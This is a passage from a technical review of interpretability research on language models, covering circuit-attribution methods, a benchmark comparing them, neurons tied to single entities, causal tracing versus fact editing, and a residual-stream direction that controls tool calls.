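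Integrated gradients is exact in the min(a, 1) example, but EAP-IG isn't guaranteed to be. Changing the inputs in equal steps may change the activations inside the network by unequal amounts. Arora and colleagues point out that EAP-IG averages the gradient over the steps and then multiplies by the activation's total change, which is accurate only if the activation also changes in roughly equal steps.

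*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as its default. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG did much worse than a slower search on the task of copying a repeated sequence. The search tries deleting connections one by one and keeps each deletion that barely changes the result. With the same number of connections, EAP-IG circuits kept 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of the four larger Pythia models, while the search circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent. The EAP-IG circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to become faithful. This is probably because the search measures the effect of each deletion with the earlier deletions already in place, whereas EAP-IG scores every connection separately.

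### Relevance propagation

*Relevance propagation* (RelP) needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value in the ordinary run. Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues published the method in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time and applied it to single neurons. In Llama models it freezes three things:

- the number by which each normalisation step divides the residual stream
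- the attention weights
- the factor σ(x) in the neurons' activation function, x·σ(x)

The min(a, 1) example shows why freezing can help. At a = 2, the function's value is 1, which is 0.5 × a. If 0.5 is treated as a constant, changing a from 0 to 2 has an estimated effect of 1, which is correct even though the ordinary gradient at a = 2 is 0. This works because the change starts from zero. If a went from 1 to 2, the true effect would be 0 but the estimate would be 0.5.

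Freezing the attention weights has a drawback too, because a component that affects the answer only by changing where a head attends gets no credit. In the Sydney example, that would include any component that directs the early head to the word "Sydney".

The method also needs a *half rule*, which halves the gradient at each multiplication, because each neuron in a Llama model multiplies two quantities that it computes from the residual stream. Suppose they are 3 and 2, so their product is 6, ignoring the frozen factor. The gradient with respect to the first is 2, so its credit is 3 × 2 = 6. The second also gets 2 × 3 = 6. The credits add up to 12, twice the product, and halving the gradient brings the total back to 6. Without this rule, a path's score would double every time it passed through an MLP layer.

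### Neurons or learned features

Researchers also have to choose what to score, and many choose learned features over single neurons, hoping that each feature will have only one meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A *transcoder* instead learns to use such features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

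In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, which map possible intermediate steps in the model's computation between a single prompt and its answer. They replaced the MLP layers with transcoders and froze the attention weights and normalisation. This made the remaining links between active features linear, so they could calculate how much each feature contributed directly to later features and to the output.

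Neither kind of learned feature reproduces the original activations exactly. If researchers leave out the difference, called the *reconstruction error*, they are studying a slightly different model. If they include it as an extra node in the circuit, part of the explanation is a vector that nobody can interpret. Raw neurons have no reconstruction error and need no extra training, but researchers long assumed that circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful.

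### Subject-verb agreement in about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, where the model had to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example. They used four types of sentence, some with a distracting noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each type, they scored the model's units on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether a noun was singular or plural. They then kept the highest-scoring units, set the rest to their average values and measured the result on 40 new pairs.

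Earlier studies often treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, before it combines them into an output. With integrated gradients over ten points, circuits made of these activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the network applies its nonlinearity to each activation separately, but not to the output coordinates, which makes training more likely to use the activations as distinct units.

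With integrated gradients, sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. RelP closed this gap: about 200 neurons were enough for nearly complete faithfulness, and replacing them removed nearly all of the preference for the right verb. The apparent advantage of learned features therefore came partly from the attribution method and partly from comparing them with the wrong units.

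This is good evidence that a small set of neurons can control a grammatical choice, but it doesn't fully explain how the model makes that choice. The attention heads kept working throughout the test, and a neuron at two token positions counts as two units. The connections were also far less sparse than the neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 to get above 80 per cent faithfulness. They also used RelP to trace how a model gets from a city to its state's capital.

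### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares attribution methods on equal terms. Its circuit tasks are the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method ranks a model's parts, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits that contain between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the connections.

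Two scores summarise the results across circuit sizes. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best. If a circuit's faithfulness were 1.5 at every size, its CPR would be 1.5 and its CMD 0.5. Favouring the right answer more strongly than the whole model does therefore improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD.

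The table gives the average CMD over five tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. Arora and colleagues added the RelP result to the benchmark's original ones.

| How the method ranks parts | Average CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.74 |
| Similarity between one part's output and another's input | 0.59 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, connections | 0.10 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.08 |
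| RelP, connections | 0.08 |

On this average, RelP ties with ordinary attribution patching of connections, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark. Of the methods in the original comparison, EAP-IG did best across all four models.

Exact patching did not always give the best result. On the name task in GPT-2 small, ranking connections by their measured effects gave a CMD of 0.02, the best in the original comparison, but in a small Qwen model it gave 0.49, while EAP-IG gave 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, and the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. If the second reason is right, more accurate estimates of single effects will not by themselves produce better circuits.

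*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes later contest entries that improved on these results. One team averaged the scores from four methods and raised the CPR for GPT-2's name task from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team chose connections more carefully, partly by dropping those whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts. Its CPR on the name task in Llama was 2.39, compared with 2.08 for EAP-IG.

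*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported first place on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a ranking of the model's parts. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, keeps roughly that many of the top-ranked parts, patches the others and adjusts the ranking to improve the result.

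A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits often favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and also note that large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because the largest circuits include almost everything. They added a measure that gives more weight to small circuits and counts only whether the circuit favours the right answer over the wrong one. On that measure, their method scored higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the unit.

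*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) found circuits that beat the Matryoshka circuits on CMD, using the benchmark's public test prompts. They also scored higher on necessity, and on necessity minus the damage to other tasks. The method patches sets of components together, from large sets to smaller ones, and learns from the effects. It can also hold some later components at their normal values so that they cannot compensate for the patching.

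The name task shows why this helps. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group of heads in GPT-2 small by itself, the backup name movers appeared more important (0.74) than the primary ones (0.14). When they prevented later components from compensating, the primary heads had the larger effect (1.16, against 0.60 for the backups). CMD and necessity are more informative than CPR for explaining what a model normally does, and on those measures this method has the better claim to be the current leader.

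The benchmark also tests methods for locating a particular piece of information inside a model. In one test, researchers swapped selected features between two science questions and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. Averaged over layers in Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction was right 85 per cent of the time when they selected raw coordinates of the residual stream and 74 per cent when they selected sparse autoencoder features. The sparse autoencoder features did not make this information easier to locate, though they may be easier for people to interpret.

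### Ranking by activation difference

A simpler way to choose neurons needs no gradient. Researchers run the model on prompts that produce a behaviour and on prompts that do not, average each neuron's activation over each set, and rank the neurons by the difference between the two averages. This is quick and works even when nobody has a good way to express the behaviour as a number. Researchers often choose "language neurons" similarly, by their activity.

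Ranking neurons by activation difference keeps the change in activation, a′ − a, from the attribution patching formula but drops the gradient. Suppose neuron A's activation differs by 5 between the two sets of prompts, but its output has no effect on later layers, so its gradient is 0. Neuron B's activation differs by only 0.5, but its gradient is 2. Ranking by activation difference puts A first, while attribution patching estimates an effect of 0 for A and 1 for B. Neuron A's activation reflects the behaviour but does not contribute to it, so the difference in its activation shows only an association.

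The benchmark did not test this ranking. The closest method it included scores a connection by how similar one part's output is to another's input, also without interventions or gradients. That method usually beat random rankings, but on the name task in Llama-3.1-8B its CMD was 0.83, worse than the 0.74 for random rankings.

Attribution scores are a better basis for choosing candidates because they estimate each part's effect. But the estimates can be wrong, and even the exact effect of one part does not show what will happen when several change together. Researchers therefore test the chosen candidates by intervening on them. For example, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used EAP-IG to choose 3,000 connections, then replaced them to test their effect on refusal.

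## The view that a few parts do the work: factual recall

Suppose that removing one neuron left a language model unable to answer questions about Barack Obama but did not change its answers about anyone else. Suppose also that activating this neuron during a question that named nobody made the model answer as though the question were about Obama. Researchers could then reasonably say they had found the part that gives the model access to facts about him. Neuroscientists have long debated whether brains contain "grandmother cells", neurons that each respond to one person or thing. Factual recall is a good place to look for similar neurons in language models, because each fact has a known right answer and facts about other subjects serve as controls.

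### Causal tracing

Much of this work builds on *causal tracing*, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
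3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved state, at one layer and one token position.

The *indirect effect* of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring late-layer states at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

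Meng and colleagues then restored early states while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, though restoring those in higher layers still had most of its effect. This pattern did not appear when they held the attention outputs at their noisy values instead. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject and add them to the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that attention heads later copy the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

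This result identifies a large region of the network, not a few parts. Restoring a single MLP layer has little effect, so researchers restore about ten adjacent layers at once, as Park and Jo (2026) explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Ten MLP layers of GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 neurons. Zhang and Nanda's comparison with word swaps suggests that the noise may also exaggerate the importance of these layers.

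The region differs between models too. *Moir* (2026), which uses tracing to decide which layers to edit, places recall in layers 2–8 of Llama-3.1-8B, 8–14 of OLMo2-7B and 8–17 of Qwen3-8B. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models for *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found that early attention layers had unusually large effects in Alibaba's Qwen models. Their tests of this effect gave conflicting results. In a small Qwen model, holding the most important attention layers to their noisy values reduced the recovery by only 8 per cent, while doing the same to the most important MLP layers reduced it by 84 per cent. But setting five adjacent attention layers to zero at the subject's last token disrupted recall. They suggest that information can take other routes through attention when one is blocked. Early attention and early MLPs probably both contribute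 to recall in these models.

### Neurons for single entities

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They chose 200 well-known people, places, organisations, films and other entities, and ran prompts about each one, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron. They converted each activation into z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded that neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a neuron's *stability score* for an entity is

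S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron whose z averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 10²/2 = 50. If the standard deviation were 5 instead, it would score 20, and if the average were 4 with a standard deviation of 2, it would score 8. A high score requires a strong and consistent response. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate "entity cell".

The base version of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and 99 per cent of its top neurons were in layers 0–5. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words.

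Because the score measures only activity, Yona and colleagues also tested each neuron's effect in two ways. In the suppression test, they multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is normal and 0 is the level for an unfamiliar name. Multiplying the activation of Obama's neuron, in layer 2, by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama to 0.12, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. A neuron passed if suppressing it substantially reduced recall for its own entity without making the model break down. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed, including 56 of the 82 for places and 26 of the 48 for people.

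The injection test used the entities that had passed. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At the placeholder they inserted an average of the vectors for many entities, which roughly carries the information that X is some entity. They then set one neuron to a value based on its activation for Obama. The test succeeded if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

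With the real names in place, the model met this standard on 109 of 262 questions. On those 109, activating the right neuron recovered the answer 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for another entity's neuron and 1.8 per cent for the average vector alone. One neuron was nearly always as good as several, since 41 of 79 entities passed with one and 42 passed with up to five.

The neurons also seem to respond to different ways of writing the same name. An entity's top neuron stayed the same for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", for "FBI" and the bureau's full name, and for "Paris" in several scripts. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test.

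### Problems with the neuron evidence

The suppression test makes a larger change than removing a neuron would. Removal takes away the neuron's contribution, a·w, while a factor of −3 replaces a·w with −3a·w, a change four times as large. The neuron then pushes the stream away from Obama, which could overwhelm other neurons that would have been enough for recall if Obama's neuron had only been removed. The 131 passes therefore show that these neurons can block recall, but they are weaker evidence that recall depends on them.

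Injection has a similar problem. Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity, ranging from 1 to 200 times the neuron's usual deviation from its average value, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this may make the result look too good, and that a single fixed strength would be a fairer test. Even so, the control shows that the effect is specific to the right neuron, because activating an arbitrary entity neuron almost never produced the right answer.

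Some of the neurons correspond to more than one entity. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Suppressing the shared neuron impaired recall for both members of each pair. Troy and Helen of Troy also share a neuron, but it passed the test only for Troy. In all three pairs the names end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the last token of the name. These neurons may therefore respond to a place, or to the word for it, in any name that contains it. Removing one would not delete knowledge of a single entity alone.

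The choice of entities also favours the method, because all 200 are popular and a model may have dedicated neurons only for names that were very common in its training text. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron could get a high score because its two activations happened to be close.

The results in other model families were much weaker. In this table, a neuron passed the injection test if the answer regained at least 30 per cent of its normal probability and did clearly better than in the controls. Here the researchers could activate up to five neurons per entity.

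| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Suppression was also less selective in OLMo-7B, where it reduced recall for the control entity too. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5, also had early entity neurons, but their effects were weaker. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain the contrast, but they did not test this.

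They describe the neurons as access points. On this account, the neuron for Obama indicates that the text is about him, and later parts of the network supply his wife's name or his birthplace. This claim is narrower than the claim that one neuron stores the facts, and it fits the evidence better, because a single neuron affected answers to different questions about the same person.

### From a city to its state's capital

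Arora and colleagues studied a question that needs two facts: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", a model might first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Earlier work at Anthropic had used learned features to find signs of these steps in another model. Arora and colleagues looked for the steps in the neurons of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the same Llama model that Yona and colleagues tested.

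The researchers scored neurons with RelP and kept the 257 that contributed most to the model's top answers. Another model had already written a short description of what each neuron responds to. The researchers used these descriptions to pick 23 neurons by hand and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4.

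Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer when suppressed, in ways that matched their labels. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Suppressing the "state" group did not change the top answer.

Scaling the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, between zero and twice its normal value, could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model still identified the state but no longer took the second step of finding its capital.

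This is good evidence that small groups of neurons control separate steps of a computation, but it is not evidence that 23 neurons are enough to carry it out. The researchers chose the 23 for their clear descriptions, the other 234 also had high scores, and the rest of the model kept working throughout. The researchers also chose the factor for each group separately.

The two neurons in the "Dallas" group are described as "primarily Houston" and "various Texas locations". Llama-3.1-8B seems to identify Dallas through a combination of neurons that also respond to other places. A method that looks for one neuron per entity would miss such a combination, even if it involved only a few neurons, which may be why the search for entity neurons did so badly in this model.

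### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues tested their account of recall by changing a model's weights. Their method, *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a lookup table. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first searches for a value v* that leads to the answer "Paris". It then replaces W with

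W′ = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ

where u is a vector with uᵀk = 1. Multiplying by k gives W′k = Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject. ROME chooses u so that the values for other keys change as little as possible. On a standard test in GPT-2 XL, it produced the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Meng and colleagues took such results as support for their claim that MLPs in the middle layers store facts.

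Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) challenged this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers where tracing gives the largest effects for that fact. They tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Editing methods usually operate on layers 4–9, and edits there still worked even though tracing placed many of the facts in other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects.

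One reason for this result is that ROME almost always succeeds. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured whether edits carried over to paraphrases and left similar subjects alone. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variation. It explained the most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with added noise, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

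Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where the network carries information about a fact during a run, whereas editing shows where someone can override that information. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. The two places can differ because the residual stream is a sum, so an edit at layer 6 can add a vector for "Paris" that outweighs whatever layers 16–20 add for "Seattle". Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit at any of these layers should succeed wherever the model stored the original fact, and its success can't confirm a location.

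This reply is convincing, and it also applies to entity neurons. Injecting Obama's neuron shows that it can override the identity of X, but doesn't show whether the model relies on that neuron when someone types "Obama". Simply removing the neuron would be a better test of that.

### Tracing compared with direct tests of editing

A more direct way to choose where to edit is to try editing each part of the network and see where it works. Park and Jo did this in masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks and can fill them in any order. They edited every possible set of four adjacent layers in turn and compared the success rates with the tracing effects.

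The rank correlation between a layer's tracing effect and how well edits to that layer worked was 0.98 in a model called LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. Tracing effects in Dream faded after the early and middle layers, but edits kept working well beyond them. Attribution and ablation agreed closely with tracing in both models, so bad tracing doesn't explain the mismatch. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

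The 0.98 for LLaDA is consistent with Hase and colleagues' result because Park and Jo averaged over many facts before comparing layers, while Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. Tracing can find the region that suits most facts without helping to choose between layers for a particular fact. Individual traces can also be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris led to layers 12, 16 and 20.

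Tracing was a good guide to editing in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which studied models that take speech as well as text. Overall, edits were more successful and more specific at the layers and words with larger tracing effects. As in LLaDA, these results are averages over many facts.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) re-examined LLaDA in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* and found evidence against the idea that one layer holds a fact. When they restored ten adjacent layers at a time, two regions had large effects, one early and one late. But when they tested layers one at a time, no MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, where 1 is full recovery. The late region had looked important only because restoring ten layers together added up many small contributions.

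In the early region, by contrast, the layers worked together. Restoring layers 0–8 as a block gave a recovery of 0.94, compared with 0.24 for the attention step in layer 0 by itself and 0.78 for the MLPs in layers 1–8. Guo and colleagues found that this attention step brings the wording of the question to the subject's position, and that the MLPs then use the subject and the wording together to look up the fact. An ordinary left-to-right model cannot do this when the subject comes first, because the subject's position receives nothing from later words. The finding may not apply to models such as Llama for this reason.

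Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied left-to-right models in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B can answer. For example, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the state at Merkel's name and still get "German" (layer 9 in their illustration). They then ran Merkel's name through only some of the earlier layers. At the skipped layers, the rest of the network received states from the same sentence about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer was still "German", the model did not need the skipped layers for this fact. In the illustration, the vectors for Merkel's name could go straight to layer 4, and layer 4's output straight to layer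 8.

For most facts, no single layer was enough, and the necessary layers were often not next to each other. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that produced the right answer, usually longer and deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains why tracing and editing disagree, because an edit can succeed at any step the answer needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. The alternative routes are weaker evidence about ordinary recall, because skipping several layers gives the next one an input it would never normally get.

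Entity neurons are compatible with recall that needs a chain of layers, because one early neuron could identify the subject and several later layers could then supply the facts. Such a chain is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that a fact is stored in one place in the network.

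## The view that a shared direction does the work: tool use

Researchers who look for entity neurons hope to trace a behaviour to particular parts. On another view, individual parts are the wrong thing to look for. Later layers receive only the sum of what components have added to the residual stream. If h₀ is the starting vector and o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs added so far, the coordinate along a direction v is

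v·h = v·h₀ + v·o₁ + v·o₂ + …

Suppose a model calls a tool whenever its coordinate along the shared direction is above 5, and twenty components each add 0.5 to a starting value of zero, bringing the coordinate to 10. Removing any one component lowers it to 9.5, so the model still calls the tool. Pushing the coordinate below 5 stops the call, whichever components raised it. If many later components also respond to this coordinate, the direction explains the behaviour better than a list of components does.

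This view is best known from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which argued that one direction controls whether chat models refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along them produced a similar trade-off between refusing too little and too much. Tool use is convenient for testing the view because, in some models, the first token of the reply shows whether the model is calling a tool.

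### Changing one verb

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. In this mode the model begins its reply with a special token if it is going to call a tool, and with ordinary text otherwise. The prompts were several hundred tokens long and contained instructions about the model's role, a description of a tool that writes files, a template showing how to format a call, and a programming task.

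Changing one verb in such a prompt could change whether the model called a tool. For example, it called the tool when asked to "save" a function in a file but answered in text when asked to "explore" the same function. The team used five execution verbs (add, build, complete, save and write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review and study). They kept 500 pairs of prompts in which the verb changed the decision, using 300 to study the mechanism and 200 to test the results.

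They then used activation patching to locate the decision, copying the residual stream at one layer and position from the execution run into the analysis run. In early layers this had an effect at the verb's position, and in later layers at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its response. At layer 24 of 36, copying the state at the last position made the model call the tool on every held-out analysis prompt.

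### The tool-call vector

The *tool-call vector* μ is the average difference between the two states at that layer and position, over the 300 training pairs:

μ = average of (h on the execution prompt − h on the analysis prompt)

On held-out analysis prompts, adding μ raised the average logit of the tool-call token from 25.11 to 32.50. The average on execution prompts was 32.28, so the share of the normal gap that the vector closed was

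(32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 7.39 / 7.17 = 1.03

Subtracting μ on execution prompts lowered the logit from 32.28 to 24.80, a drop 1.04 times the size of the gap. Gong and colleagues report these figures as the vector's sufficiency and necessity. Both interventions changed the decision on every held-out prompt.

Part of this result is unsurprising. Copying the whole state had already changed every decision, so some difference between the two states had to cause the change. Adding μ also moves the average analysis state roughly to the average execution state. The new finding is that one vector works for every prompt, regardless of its programming task or which of the ten verbs it contains.

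The team repeated the test at neighbouring layers with separate prompts. Adding a vector built at layer 22 induced tool calls on 82 per cent of analysis prompts, but when the vector was subtracted, the model still called the tool on 46 per cent of execution prompts. Layer 24 was the earliest layer they tested where both adding and subtracting the vector worked completely. Adding a random vector of the same length at layer 24 induced calls on 19 per cent of analysis prompts, so a large disturbance in a random direction can sometimes trigger a call, but much less reliably.

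### Other tools and longer conversations

If the direction represents a general decision to call a tool, it should work on prompts unlike those used to find it. Gong and colleagues tested it on requests to search the web, query a database and send an email, with new tools and new verbs such as "retrieve" and "dispatch". They kept the direction fixed but adjusted the vector's length for each kind of request. Adding the vector induced calls on all 300 no-call prompts, and subtracting it stopped calls on all 300 matching prompts. Random vectors of the same length changed no decisions.

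A harder test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. These contained 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered the model 16 to 43 tools. Without adjustment, subtracting the coding vector stopped 36.7 per cent of the calls the model would otherwise have made. Adding it induced calls on 70.0 per cent of the turns where the model would otherwise have answered in text. Random vectors changed 1.5 and 0.0 per cent of these decisions, respectively.

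The transfer is only partial. Adding the vector raised the tool-call logit by 19.42 on average in these conversations, more than twice as much as on the coding prompts, yet 30 per cent of the replies still began with text, presumably because the tool-call logit started much further below the text logit in those cases. Across the seven models tested, each with its own vector, suppression ranged from 37 to 97 per cent and induction from 7.5 to 92 per cent. The lowest induction figure was for Qwen3.5-4B, even though the team had built that model's vector from conversations in the same benchmark.

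The vector also affected requests that contained no instruction, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". Subtracting it from Qwen3-8B's state stopped 93 per cent of the calls on 160 such requests. At one and a half times the strength, it stopped all of them, while a random vector stopped 16 per cent. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, a random vector at that strength stopped 74 per cent of calls. Stopping a call is therefore weaker evidence than inducing one, because damaging the model's computation can also stop a call.

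Other signals related to tools do not give this kind of control. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) patched a signal in Qwen3-32B that represents how tool calls depend on earlier ones. The patch shifted a later readout but never moved the model's next call in the expected direction.

### A tendency to call, and its suppression

The vector is a difference between two kinds of prompt, so it alone cannot show whether execution verbs promote a call or analysis verbs prevent one. To find out, Gong and colleagues added neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process" and removed parts of the prompt's format. The table gives the average probability that the model opened a tool call.

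| Parts of the format included | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and call template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Without the call template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Call template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The template creates a strong tendency to call the tool, and the tool description makes this tendency depend more on the request. With the full format, the model called the tool often when the request used a neutral verb, only slightly more often with an execution verb, and almost never with an analysis verb. The tendency also requires a task, because the model made no calls in response to greetings, empty messages or unrelated questions.

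The effect of a verb depends on which tool is available. "Review" led to calls on 4 per cent of requests when the model had the tool for writing files, and on 100 per cent when it had a tool for submitting reviews. The model seems to respond to whether the available tool fits the request, rather than to a list of words that mean "call" or "do not call".

To see how this difference arises, the researchers measured how far apart the two kinds of prompt were along the direction at each layer. The gap was close to zero for the first 15 layers and grew sharply in layers 20–23. A probe could distinguish requests for execution from requests for analysis as early as layer 1, so the information was available long before it appeared along the direction that controls the tool call.

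In layers 20–23, MLP layers supplied 78 per cent of the components' output along the direction, and attention heads supplied the rest. Gong and colleagues used transcoders to divide the MLP outputs into learned features. Features that were more active on analysis prompts accounted for about two-thirds of the total size of the contributions, so the mechanism is mostly, but not entirely, suppression. The analysis side also contributed more in the other models with results for these features, though in Qwen3.5-9B it contributed only 1.3 times as much as the other side.

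The team then switched off the five features with the largest suppressive effects, out of 655,360. Tool calls on analysis prompts rose from 3.0 to 25.5 per cent, while switching off five random suppressive features gave a rate of 2.5 per cent. But removing the top five closed only 9 per cent of the gap along the direction, so most of the suppression came from elsewhere.

### Restoring only the coordinate

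The shared-direction view predicts more than successful steering. If researchers disturb many of the components that write to the direction, resetting only the state's coordinate along it to the original value should restore the original decision, even though the rest of the state is still disturbed.

To test this, Gong and colleagues swapped the outputs of MLP layers 20 to 23 between the two prompts in each pair, at the last position. They then restored either the coordinate along the tool-call vector or everything except that coordinate at layer 24. The table shows how often the model called the tool.

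| Intervention | Execution prompts | Analysis prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% |
| Swap the MLP outputs | 93% | 95% |
| Swap, then restore only the coordinate | 100% | 0% |
| Swap, then restore everything except the coordinate | 58% | 99.5% |

The result for analysis prompts is the best evidence for this view. Swapping the MLP outputs produced tool calls on almost all of these prompts, and correcting a single number stopped all the calls. Correcting the state's thousands of other dimensions did not have this effect.

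On the execution prompts, the coordinate alone didn't determine whether the model called the tool. The swap removed about three-quarters of the gap along the direction, yet the model still called the tool 93 per cent of the time. Restoring the rest of the state left the coordinate at this intermediate value, but the rate fell to 58 per cent.

These experiments support the claim that the decision passes through the direction at layer 24. They don't show how the network combines the tool description, the template and the request to produce the coordinate. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an explicit instruction and an implied one may produce the same state in different ways.

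### Many components on both sides

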